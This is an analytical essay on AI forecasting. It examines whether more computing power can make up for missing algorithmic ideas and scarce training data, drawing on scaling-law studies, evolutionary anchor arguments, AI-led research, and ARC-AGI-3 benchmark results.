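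The same results weaken the idea that algorithms improve at a steady rate that forecasters can extrapolate. If developers kept training the same modern design on ever larger computers without discovering anything new, their efficiency would appear to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. It would not grow at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Much of what forecasters have recorded as a stream of new ideas may therefore be the effect of one idea from 2017, the Transformer, whose advantage grew as developers used more computing power.

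The exact figures are uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how best to enlarge an LSTM, and better settings might shrink its disadvantage. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training. But the two largest sources still made up most of the total when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% either way.

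Progress looks much smoother from outside, judged by models' test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. A model's predicted score on a test depends on the model's capability minus the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The calculation uses no information about dates or compute, yet the best models' capability rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

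A straight line like this could equally mean that growth in compute leads researchers to new ideas as they are needed, or that compute produced most of the progress and hid long gaps between important ideas. Compute, data, spending and the number of researchers all rose together, so the line alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Older comparisons have the same difficulty. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a survey by Katja Grace, which found that gains from algorithms had been 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware in fields including chess, Go and physics simulation. We would expect similar rates if hardware drives ideas, but Grace warned that progress in the fields she surveyed was probably unusually quick and easy to measure.

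### Yudkowsky's objection to biological forecasts

In a 2021 essay written as an imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, Yudkowsky argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence, and how much computing power a builder with a given amount of knowledge would need. People can graph only the first, and Yudkowsky thinks that being badly wrong about either of the other two is enough to ruin the forecast.

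He compares the brain's computation with its energy use. Nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy in very different ways. He thinks they also use computation in very different ways, and that people take comparisons of their computing power seriously only because they understand computation in the brain less well than digestion.

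The analogy with energy use is a good argument against treating the brain's computing power as a best guess of what AI will need, but a weaker one against treating it as a rough upper limit. Chips can do useful work without being as energy-efficient as brains, so 20 watts was never a plausible threshold. Computation is closer to what a learner must do, and a machine with far more computing power than a brain should not fail for lack of it, provided its designers know how to use it.

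Yudkowsky answered that this last condition is the entire problem. A calculation based on a brain-sized network sets a ceiling only if such a network, trained in the usual way, can become intelligent at all. He suspected it could not. He expected that merely enlarging the GPT design would bring performance to a plateau not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level people might expect of a GPT-4.

That guess has done poorly, though the test is imperfect. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 largely by training a bigger model of the conventional kind. It scores 2.09 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. GPT-4.5 therefore covered almost half the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but some of that gain may reflect improvements OpenAI had also made to its data and methods. The rest came with a change of method, training models to reason at length.

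Another of Yudkowsky's challenges has held up better. He argued that if algorithms improved as slowly as Cotra assumed, pre-Transformer methods should be able to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, with about twice its compute, which he found absurd. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gap for 2017 training runs, which suggests that he was right and that a smooth average rate of progress hides the effect of a change in architecture.

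Even so, a developer who had never thought of the Transformer could in principle have reached the same results by using 77 times as much compute, which at recent growth rates means waiting about three years. If every future breakthrough is like that, compute can feasibly substitute for ideas. Yudkowsky's position requires that no feasible amount of compute can make up for the absence of some breakthroughs. The ability to keep learning without losing old skills might be one of those, since a model whose weights stay fixed after training cannot store new skills in them, however large it is.

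Yudkowsky also argued that people keep learning how to build things and seldom forget, so the computing power needed for human-level AI can only fall over time, while the amount available rises. Eventually, the available computing power must be enough. He regards this as a good reason to expect human-level AI someday, but he doesn't think it helps predict the year.

### A missing algorithm that present hardware could run

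Byrnes takes the objection further. He thinks the human cortex runs a powerful learning algorithm that researchers have not yet discovered but that existing computers could run. On this view, language models are a different kind of system, and making them larger does not bring researchers closer to discovering the algorithm. A small group might then suddenly develop AI with human-like learning, using much less hardware than today's developers own.

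Computers may already be fast enough to match the human brain. A single H100 chip reaches the speed that Carlsmith thought was probably sufficient, and the fastest supercomputer reached it in 2008. If that speed is sufficient, the hardware for a single mind has existed for eighteen years, but nobody has yet developed software that learns as flexibly as humans.

Defenders of the premise can reply that one supercomputer was never enough for research. Moravec predicted that serious work would begin only when such power became cheap, because nobody would tie up a rare machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Researchers also need to run an experiment many times with small changes. By that standard, the relevant date is when thousands of people could each afford a brain's worth of computation for months, which happened only in the past few years.

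Moravec had another reply to people who thought the hardware was already good enough, but it no longer holds. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, he allowed that their view might seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing". Eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second, enough to overwhelm the computers of the time. Computers now routinely process video and sound at that rate. A lack of hardware could explain why the robots of 2000 saw poorly, but it is a much weaker explanation of why the systems of 2026 do not learn a job the way an employee does.

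Chess is one way to test whether software can lag behind hardware that is already sufficient. Christiano commissioned experiments comparing Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with Stockfish 8, a strong program from about twenty years later. The experiments used a version of Stockfish without a neural network so that the comparison would not depend on the huge amounts of computation needed to train one.

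With the modern program, a team in 1995 could have won the championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. The hardware of the time was therefore good enough for much better chess than anyone achieved with it, but the missing ideas took years to develop. Byrnes believes AI is in the same situation now.

The experiments also suggest that the missing software ideas cut the required computation fiftyfold over twenty years, halving it about every three and a half years. The old program, running on modern hardware, would have won the championship at less than a thousandth of the winner's cost. For a target as modest as winning in 1995, hardware contributed several times as much as software on a logarithmic scale.

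The answer reverses for a harder target. The old programs gain so little from extra computation at high levels that no practical amount would bring them up to the standard of 2015, so nearly all the credit for reaching that standard belongs to software. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes the same effect in image recognition. People who credit hardware and people who credit ideas disagree partly about which target to use.

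No system yet learns as flexibly as humans do, so there is no old program that could be scaled up to calculate how much computing power better ideas would save. Byrnes may be right that they would save an enormous amount. But many well-funded people have looked for a better learning algorithm, and their failure so far is some evidence that it is difficult to find, or that people need large computers to recognise it. That weakens the case for expecting one soon, even if it would run on a single chip.

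### Could a search on the scale of evolution find it?

One argument for premise 3 is that enough computing power could replace human insight. Evolution produced human learning through a process that involved no understanding. A sufficiently powerful computer could imitate that process by varying designs at random and keeping the ones that learn best. If the search is large enough, it should succeed.

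Cotra's evolution anchor, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is an estimate of how large the search would have to be, assuming that one repetition of evolution would be enough. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found in 2012 that the existence of human beings supports this assumption much less than it appears to.

Whether intelligent life arises on one in ten planets like the early Earth or on one in a trillion, a large enough universe could contain somebody wondering how intelligence evolved. Such observers will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, as we do on Earth, because nobody is around to ask the question on the planets where it failed.

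A programmer should expect to need about ten simulated evolutions to get an intelligent species if the odds of each producing one are one in ten, and about a trillion if the odds are one in a trillion. Needing a trillion would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁵³.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's own existence should shift these odds. Under a rule called the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. In this example, that would favour the easy theory by a factor of a hundred billion. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist. Some planets have observers under both theories, so neither gains much. Anyone unsure which rule is correct cannot treat human existence as strong evidence that intelligence was easy to evolve.

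Shulman and Bostrom then looked for evidence that this problem does not affect. Human observers must have ancestors who became intelligent, but other branches of life did not have to become intelligent for us to exist. Crows and octopuses solve new problems well, and their last common ancestors with humans were much simpler animals. Similar abilities that evolved separately several times on one planet are probably not a trillion-to-one accident. This suggests that much of what human learning requires was not extremely unlikely to evolve, but it doesn't show the same for abilities unique to people, such as full language, which evolved only once.

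The timing of evolution also suggests that getting from the first nervous systems to humans did not take several extremely unlikely steps, although it might have taken one. If a step is so unlikely that it never happens on most planets, then on the few where it does, it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the time available. Several such steps would tend to be spread across the whole history of life, around four billion years, and would be unlikely to all fall within the roughly 600 million years between the first nervous systems and humans.

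After these corrections, Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic form of the evolutionary argument survives largely intact. It gives some reason to believe that a big enough search would work, but no reason to expect one soon. The largest training run that looked feasible for 2030 was about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is nearly twelve orders of magnitude more. If compute grew fourfold every year, closing that gap would take about 19 years. If it grew 50% a year, a rate chip factories might sustain, it would take about 66.

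Engineers can shorten an evolutionary search by selecting directly for learning ability, whereas natural selection also rewarded traits such as disease resistance and sharp teeth. They can also start from designs and training methods that already work. Both shortcuts require some knowledge of what to look for, so as the search needs less computation, it relies more on the ideas it was supposed to replace.

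### Can AI systems supply the ideas?

By 2026 developers had a more practical way to use computing power to look for new ideas, by running AI systems as researchers. If this works, premise 3 becomes easier to defend, because a company that could not think of the right architecture could buy more chips and have thousands of AI systems search for it.

AI developers report that their systems are rapidly taking on more of the work of AI development. Anthropic (2026) said in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can complete well-defined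 research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It next aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

If AI did that 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would take 74% of the original time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would be ten times as fast. The speedup is therefore modest until AI does nearly all the work, and then it grows quickly. Faster research could then produce AI that is better at research, which is the feedback that Davidson modelled.

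Neither company has measured how fast it finds new ideas. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude leads the work, which people still supervise. OpenAI's staff set the research priorities, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The amount of code a model writes is an even weaker indicator of progress on new ideas, since a new architecture may take only a few hundred lines.

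There is little independent evidence, and it is less favourable. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases cannot establish a general rule, but they fit the pattern in the companies' figures, in which AI is much better at carrying out research than at deciding what is worth doing or recognising when it has succeeded.

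If AI were already speeding up discovery substantially, the effect should eventually appear in measures of new models' capabilities. Ho and colleagues designed their scale partly to detect such accelerations. Scores on Epoch AI's regularly updated version rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, with no obvious break in the trend. This doesn't rule out a substantial speedup, because most of the automation Anthropic reports took place after February 2026 and may not yet have affected released models.

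Artificial researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and the experiments most relevant to premise 3 may require a lot of computing power. If the best architectures show their advantage only at large scale, as the Transformer did, artificial researchers who can test only small models could discard the right idea, however many of them there are. Automated research also works best where a computer can score each attempt quickly. A computer can detect within hours that a change has reduced the computation needed for training, but to find out whether a system still has its old skills after months of learning new ones, someone has to design a test that reproduces those months and run it enough times to compare architectures.

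## Can more computing power make up for less data?

More computing power can replace some missing data, but in experiments with language models it has so far cut the data needed by a factor of only about ten. Developers train these models on around a hundred thousand times as many words as a child hears. Repeating the same text in training eventually stops helping, however much computing power is used, and researchers have got past such limits only by changing the training method.

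### How much more do models read than children?

In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more words than a child might hear, with a limit of either 10 million or 100 million. According to *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), children receive 10 million words in their first two to five years and roughly 100 million by age 12.

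Current language models typically train on trillions of words, as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) notes. Each trillion is 10,000 times what a child has heard by age twelve. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers now use up to about 2,000 tokens for each of a model's weights. At that ratio, a model with eight billion weights would train on 16 trillion tokens. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so this is about 12 trillion words, or 120,000 times what a twelve-year-old has heard.

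This comparison leaves out everything children learn by seeing and touching. If the senses deliver one megabyte a second for 16 waking hours a day, a child takes in about 250 terabytes by age 12, while 12 trillion words of plain text take up about 70 terabytes. By that count, the child has more data than the model. But much of what the eyes deliver is repetitive, since a kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next. Children born blind also still learn to talk.

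Evolution also shaped the architecture children start with, but it did not give them a stock of examples comparable to the trillions of words used to train language models. The genome's 750 megabytes could hold only about 125 million words of plain text, roughly as many as a child encounters while growing up.

A language model also learns far more than most twelve-year-olds know, including tax law, organic chemistry and a dozen languages. It would be fairer to ask how much text a model needs to learn only what a child knows. BabyLM comes closer to this comparison by testing grammar. One of its tests presents pairs of sentences such as "the cats are asleep" and "the cats is asleep", and a model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

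Copying the circumstances of childhood has had mixed results. Many entrants in the first challenge tried a curriculum, in which the model reads simple material before harder material, but a systematic test of such curricula, described in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), found few improvements. In the fleeting-memory experiments, models learned language better when their memory of earlier words faded, as a person's does. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces that the 2026 round extends the challenge beyond English.

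### How model size and data trade off

Researchers usually measure a language model's error as its loss on new text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 would have a loss of about 3.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts this loss. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published the most widely used one in 2022, and researchers call it the Chinchilla law:

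*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. *E* is the error that remains for any model, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little text.

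Adding weights shrinks only the second term. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) fitted the formula to models with between 14 million and 600 million weights. With their values (*E* = 1.35, *A* = 205, *B* = 16,597, α = 0.283 and β = 0.435), a model with 100 million weights needs about 21 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3, while one with 600 million weights needs about 5.3 billion. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had also reported in 2020 that larger models reach a given loss with fewer tokens.

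Even an infinitely large model would need 1.6 billion tokens to reach that loss, so enlarging the 600-million-weight model could reduce the number of tokens needed by at most a factor of 3.3. These numbers are illustrative because the fitted values are uncertain, but any formula of this form implies a minimum amount of text that extra weights cannot replace.

Developers will probably need ways to train models with less data. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows about 3% a year, while the compute used to train language models on text grows fourfold each year. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the amount of training text in tokens, so a developer who splits a fourfold increase evenly between them doubles both. After five years, that developer would need 32 times as much text, but the supply of web text would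 have grown by only about 16%.

Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030. At the 20 tokens per weight that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, that run would need about 800 trillion tokens, fifty times the 16 trillion in the example above. Epoch AI's range for the largest run that the supply of data would allow extended from below 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to far above it, so text may or may not run short this decade.

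### Unlimited computing power, 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues tested what happens when compute is plentiful but text is scarce. They limited the training data to 200 million tokens of web text, about 150 million words, and looked for the lowest loss they could reach with any amount of computation.

The researchers first tried the standard practice of training on the text several times and enlarging the model. Both steps eventually made the results worse. A model trained on the same pages too many times starts to memorise their accidental details, and its loss on new text rises, a problem called overfitting. After tuning, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

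The first improvement was much stronger weight decay. This technique shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, so a weight stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, larger models did better every time, and the loss followed

3.43 + 0.05/*N*^1.02,

with *N* in billions of weights.

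The 3.43 is a limit on what compute can achieve with this method and this text. At 1.4 billion weights, the second term is already below 0.04, so a model with a thousand times as many weights would gain less than 0.04. Training it for the same number of passes would take at least a thousand times as much computation. A forecaster who extrapolated from the steady progress of small models might miss that this progress was about to end.

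The next improvement was to train several models on the same text, with different random starting weights and a different order of examples, and average their predictions. The averaged predictions of three models with 300 million weights each were better than the limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a passage often contains several clues to the next word, and a single model tends to rely on one kind of clue, while separately trained models rely on different kinds.

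Kim and colleagues then estimated the loss if the number and size of the models both grew without limit. The table shows the result and the data saving, measured as how many times more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Equally likely choices | Saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice, best result | 3.75 | 43 | – |
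| One model with strong weight decay, fitted limit | 3.43 | 31 | 2.29× |
| Many such models averaged, fitted limit | 3.17 | 24 | 5.17× |

The last figure depends on an extrapolation that is itself based on another extrapolation. The best combination the researchers actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion weights each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They also found savings of more than fivefold at up to 1.6 billion tokens, again using fitted limits, and their curves suggest that the factor would stay about the same with more text.

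Using many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but a single small model can keep much of the benefit. Kim and colleagues had eight models jointly generate text, then trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The small model kept 83% of the improvement that came from using all eight.

All three rows use the same 200 million tokens. With each method, the loss approached a limit or began to rise, and changing the method lowered it further. The changes were simple and old, but someone had to think of combining them, and the larger savings in data also needed a lot of computation.

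### The tenfold result and the remaining gap

The research company Q Labs runs an open challenge to reach the lowest loss on 100 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute or time. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that ten averaged models, each with 1.8 billion weights, had matched the loss that ordinarily takes a billion tokens to reach. By June, Mandal, Berman and colleagues had raised this tenfold saving in data to 12.9-fold (*q0*, 2026).

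The method produces many models from a single training run instead of training each from scratch. The run alternates between large changes to the weights, which move the model away from its current solution, and small ones, which let it settle on a new one. Each time it settles, the program saves a copy. Each new copy learns partly from the predictions of the one before, and the final system gives more influence to copies that correct the others' mistakes. The largest version combined 480 copies from five such runs.

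That version made 960 passes through the text, so it processed 96 billion tokens to match a reference model trained on about 1.3 billion fresh ones. It therefore processed roughly 75 times as many tokens to cut the amount of text needed by a factor of 12.9. A smaller version with 256 passes had already cut it by a factor of 12, so nearly quadrupling the computation raised that factor by only 8%.

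The 12.9-fold and fivefold savings are not directly comparable, because Slowrun measures entries against a fixed set of reference models, while Kim and colleagues compared their method with a standard recipe they had already tuned to reuse its text. Most of the figures from Mandal and colleagues also come from a single training run for each setting. On a set of simple question-answering tests, Mandal and colleagues found a larger saving, 16-fold.

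If the 12.9-fold saving holds, a gap of 120,000 shrinks to about 9,300. Accounting for how little a child knows reduces the gap more. If 99% of a model's training text teaches it things no twelve-year-old knows, the original gap falls to 1,200, and the 12.9-fold saving reduces that to about 90. Nobody has measured that percentage. But unless it is well above 99%, or Slowrun's savings grow a great deal at larger scale, present methods still need many times more language than a child.

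### How much is a second reading worth?

New scaling laws published in 2026 suggest that savings from rereading may shrink as models grow. The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with up to 16 passes through the same text, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is

*P* × *R* × *N*/*U*,

where *R* is the number of extra passes, *U* the number of different tokens and *P* a fitted constant. Rereading still teaches the model something, but it also does damage, and the damage is greater for a large model with little text. In the version that fits best, each extra pass does more harm than the last.

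Lovelace and colleagues tested the formula by using it to choose a model to train with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. It recommends 2.2 billion weights and three passes through the data, while the Chinchilla law, which counts a reread token as a new one, recommends 700 million weights and ten passes. When they trained both models, the larger one reached a perplexity of 17.7 and the smaller one 20.4, where a lower number means better prediction of the next token. Strong weight decay cut the penalty by about 70%, which helps explain why it worked so well for Kim and colleagues.

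Qin and colleagues instead count a reread token as a fraction of a new one. That fraction shrinks with each pass, so the total benefit of rereading has a limit. By their fitted values, for a model with 600 million weights and 20 tokens per weight, endless rereading would help at most as much as adding new text four times the size of the original dataset. For a model with seven billion weights, the limit is about one and a half times. The second figure is an extrapolation well beyond the models they trained.

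If that trend continues, rereading will help least in the largest models, where developers most need to save text. But the fits by Kim and colleagues suggest that the saving stays constant as models grow. Part of the difference is that most of the models Kim and colleagues trained had more weights than tokens, and the formula of Qin and colleagues predicts a larger benefit from rereading when text is that scarce. Neither group trained a model close to frontier size, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

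Other methods give smaller gains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, hid random tokens in a second copy of each passage, which made the text harder for the model to memorise. When added to strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much text.

### Does reinforcement learning avoid the limit?

Reinforcement learning seems to offer a way around a shortage of text, because the model produces its own attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. More compute then means more attempts. But this kind of training has ceilings too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that a model's success rate after using compute *C* follows an S-shaped curve:

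*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*).

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply it improves. If *B* were 1, reaching 90% of the gain would take nine times *C*_mid, and reaching 99% would take 99 times *C*_mid.

Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems and fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of chip time. The fitted curve closely predicted the model's performance at 100,000 hours. At this size, their best method had a ceiling of 61% success on problems held back from training.

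Many popular refinements made the model reach its ceiling faster without raising it much, but some changes did raise it. In one experiment, the programs that generated answers and the programs that learned from them had been calculating slightly different probabilities. More training would not have fixed this mismatch, but storing certain numbers more precisely in the model's last layer did, and the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Khatri and colleagues also found that a method that looks better in short runs can have a lower ceiling.

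This training also differs from the way a student learns from a few examples. The model usually produces 768 answers before each update of its weights. At that rate, the longest run of 7,400 updates involved about 5.7 million attempts at some 52,000 problems, or more than a hundred per problem.

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) estimated how much reinforcement learning it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. In OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times as much compute to think raised the model's score in a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times as much compute to produce the gain that came from 100 times as much compute for thinking.

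Ord then compared thinking with ordinary training on text. Earlier estimates suggested that 1,000 times as much thinking is worth about 100 times as much ordinary training, which is roughly the step between GPT generations. Doubling the exponent again turns 1,000 (10³) into a million (10⁶). On this estimate, gaining a GPT generation through reinforcement learning alone requires a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

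According to Ord, developers had already made about a millionfold increase by October 2025, which at most doubled their total training cost because they started from almost nothing. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by a million, and would take ten years if training compute grew fourfold a year.

This estimate is rough because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 charts, most of the evidence comes from one company, and the calculation assumes that methods stay the same. Ord expected cheap gains from reinforcement learning to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase. Yet the best models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at about the same pace until September 2026. This is consistent with his view, because he expected developers to keep improving performance by having models think longer. The scores show that progress can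 continue for a while after one source of it becomes expensive.

### Could synthetic data and better algorithms close the gap?

Optimists reply that models can write their own training text. Qin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rewriting web pages in other styles made training about three times as fast. In other experiments they cite, a mixture with 30% rewritten text made it five to ten times as fast. In their own experiments, a small language model wrote up to 16 versions of each document. Training on these versions helped the smallest models most, and they extrapolate that it would not usefully benefit models with seven billion weights or more.

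Better paraphrases of the training documents might help more. But a paraphrase can contain only what was in the original document and what the model writing it learned in training, and that model has usually been trained on far more text than any child encounters. If the improvement comes from that earlier training, the new model still depends on as much human text as before.

Synthetic data is more promising where a computer can check the result. A program that verifies proofs or runs code can reject wrong answers, so the model can learn things that nobody has written down. This is a strong reason to expect further progress in mathematics and programming. Synthetic data helps less with much of what a new employee learns, such as how to write a report that won't annoy her manager, because no program can reliably check the result.

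Researchers may still find much better algorithms for learning from less data, because they have only recently had a reason to look for them. While text was plentiful and chips were scarce, they mostly tried to save compute. Q Labs reported its tenfold gain within a few weeks of starting, which suggests that some improvements were easy to find. Children also show that language can be learned from this little speech, at least with a human brain and senses.

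Small refinements alone are unlikely to be enough. Closing a 9,300-fold gap would take 35 gains of 1.3-fold each, even if they multiplied fully, and Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in compute efficiency overlap. A new architecture might be worth many such refinements combined, as the Transformer was for compute, but these scaling laws can't be used to predict when someone will find one.

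An AI might learn as flexibly as a human even if its initial training takes far more data than a person needs. Training a model on trillions of words is practical if it only has to happen once and the model can then learn each new job from a few examples and remember what it learned.

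## How well do today's systems learn unfamiliar tasks?

The best AI systems can now learn a small, unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person, which no leading model could do in March 2026. This improvement came not only from bigger models but also from training them to reason at length and giving them better ways to keep track of what they had worked out. It is still unclear how much the models had practised on similar games, and the games are much simpler than a job.

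### Learning from examples in the prompt

A trained language model can pick up a new task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Suppose a shop gives large blue shirts the code BSL and small red hats the code RHS. A model that reads those two examples can work out that the code for a medium green scarf is GSM. Its weights stay the same, and the examples are just part of the text it uses to calculate the next token.

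OpenAI drew attention to the ability in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text, but after a few examples in the prompt it could translate sentences, do simple sums or use an invented word. OpenAI also trained smaller versions, and larger models generally gained more from the examples. Nobody had programmed a method for learning from examples, so many people concluded that scale had produced one. If they were right, premise 3 would be much easier to satisfy, because a large enough network would become a flexible learner during ordinary training.

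Text from the web is full of translations, quizzes and coded lists, so the examples in a prompt may only help the model recognise which familiar task the user wants. Testing it on unfamiliar tasks is the only way to find out whether it can also learn a new task from examples.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at new tasks, given its prior knowledge and experience. He distinguished this from skill, which is how well the system performs a task now. By this definition, Sutskever's programming student who practised less is the more intelligent of the two. Because the definition accounts for prior knowledge, a Spanish speaker who learns Portuguese in three months has not shown more intelligence than a Japanese speaker who takes a year.

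Chollet published the paper with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then has to apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell right. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that every black area completely enclosed by the lines has turned yellow.

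People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. They need no school knowledge, only basic ideas such as that a shape has an inside and an outside. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes.

### A game without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games. According to its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

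One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to find out which shape they control, where it can go, what happens when it meets a guard, and how to predict where the patrols will be. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model worked through similar problems when the foundation gave it a tool for running code. The model wrote a program to find routes through the maze, then added others for combat and patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

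The foundation scores players by how many actions they need, because a quick learner should waste few moves. For each level, it ranks the people who completed it by number of actions and takes the middle one as the human baseline, *h*. A system that completes the level in *a* actions scores

(*h*/*a*)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline therefore earns 25%, and a level the system does not complete earns nothing. In official tests, the foundation stops the system after five times the baseline. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count as actions.

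Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned earlier. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it needed twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it would score 10%.

The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, but this does not mean a typical person would score 100%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimated from the logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The baseline has also become easier to match. It was originally the second-best player's result, which rewarded luck, according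 to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### The record so far

Scores on the older puzzles rose slowly and then quickly. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 97.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored about 3% in spring 2025. The best commercial model reached 37.6% by that December, and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% seven months later.

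ARC-AGI-3 took even less time. The table gives scores on the foundation's private games, first with the same standard setup for every company, then with each company's own way of managing the model's memory. The December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's announcement.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Company's own memory management |
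|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A model could score 0.50% by finishing only the first level of every five-level game, using more than three and a half times as many actions as the baseline. By September, with OpenAI's software managing its memory, GPT-6 Astra was using fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

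The ARC Prize Foundation found that the leading models either fail to work out a game or play it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to need many more actions than people even on games it could finish. This pattern may be why scores jumped so suddenly. A model that almost understands a game gets very little credit, so a modest improvement in understanding can raise its score a lot.

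### Why did the same model score 62.7% and 99.9%?

To play these games, a model needs software called a harness, which sends it each new screen and carries out its moves. The harness that the foundation used in July didn't preserve GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part.

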